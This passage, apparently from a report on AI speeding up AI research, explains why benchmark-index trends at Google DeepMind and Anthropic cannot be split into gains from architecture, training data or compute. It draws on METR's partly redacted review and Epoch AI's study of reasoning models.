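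The remark doesn't have to contradict the October report. As improvements become harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep up a steady pace. With $r = 1.4$ and constant effort, each doubling of software efficiency would take 1.64 times as long as the last. AI could therefore be supplying much of the additional effort at Google DeepMind without any acceleration in the index. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview, or the chief executive may have described recent successes by a looser standard than the one used in a safety report.

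### Architecture, data and compute in these findings

The public evidence doesn't show whether AI is helping mainly with architecture or with training data. A benchmark index rises the same way whether a company finds a better learning rule, writes better tasks or trains for longer. METR saw separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning and the compute used in each, and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress, and METR published no breakdown of the acceleration by stage of training. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

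Google mentions compute in its explanation of Gemini 4 Argon's score but does not say how much of the remaining progress came from design and how much from data. In Anthropic's case, METR could rule out only one cause, faster growth in training compute.

An earlier acceleration across the industry is just as hard to attribute to a single cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with models that don't. On three of four measures, the best fit was a sudden jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast for the reasoning models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. But within the same few months, developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, let models produce long chains of reasoning, and spend more compute on each answer. The learning method is part of the architecture,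 the training problems are data, and the longer answers need chips, so even this fairly clear change in trend came from architecture, data and compute together.
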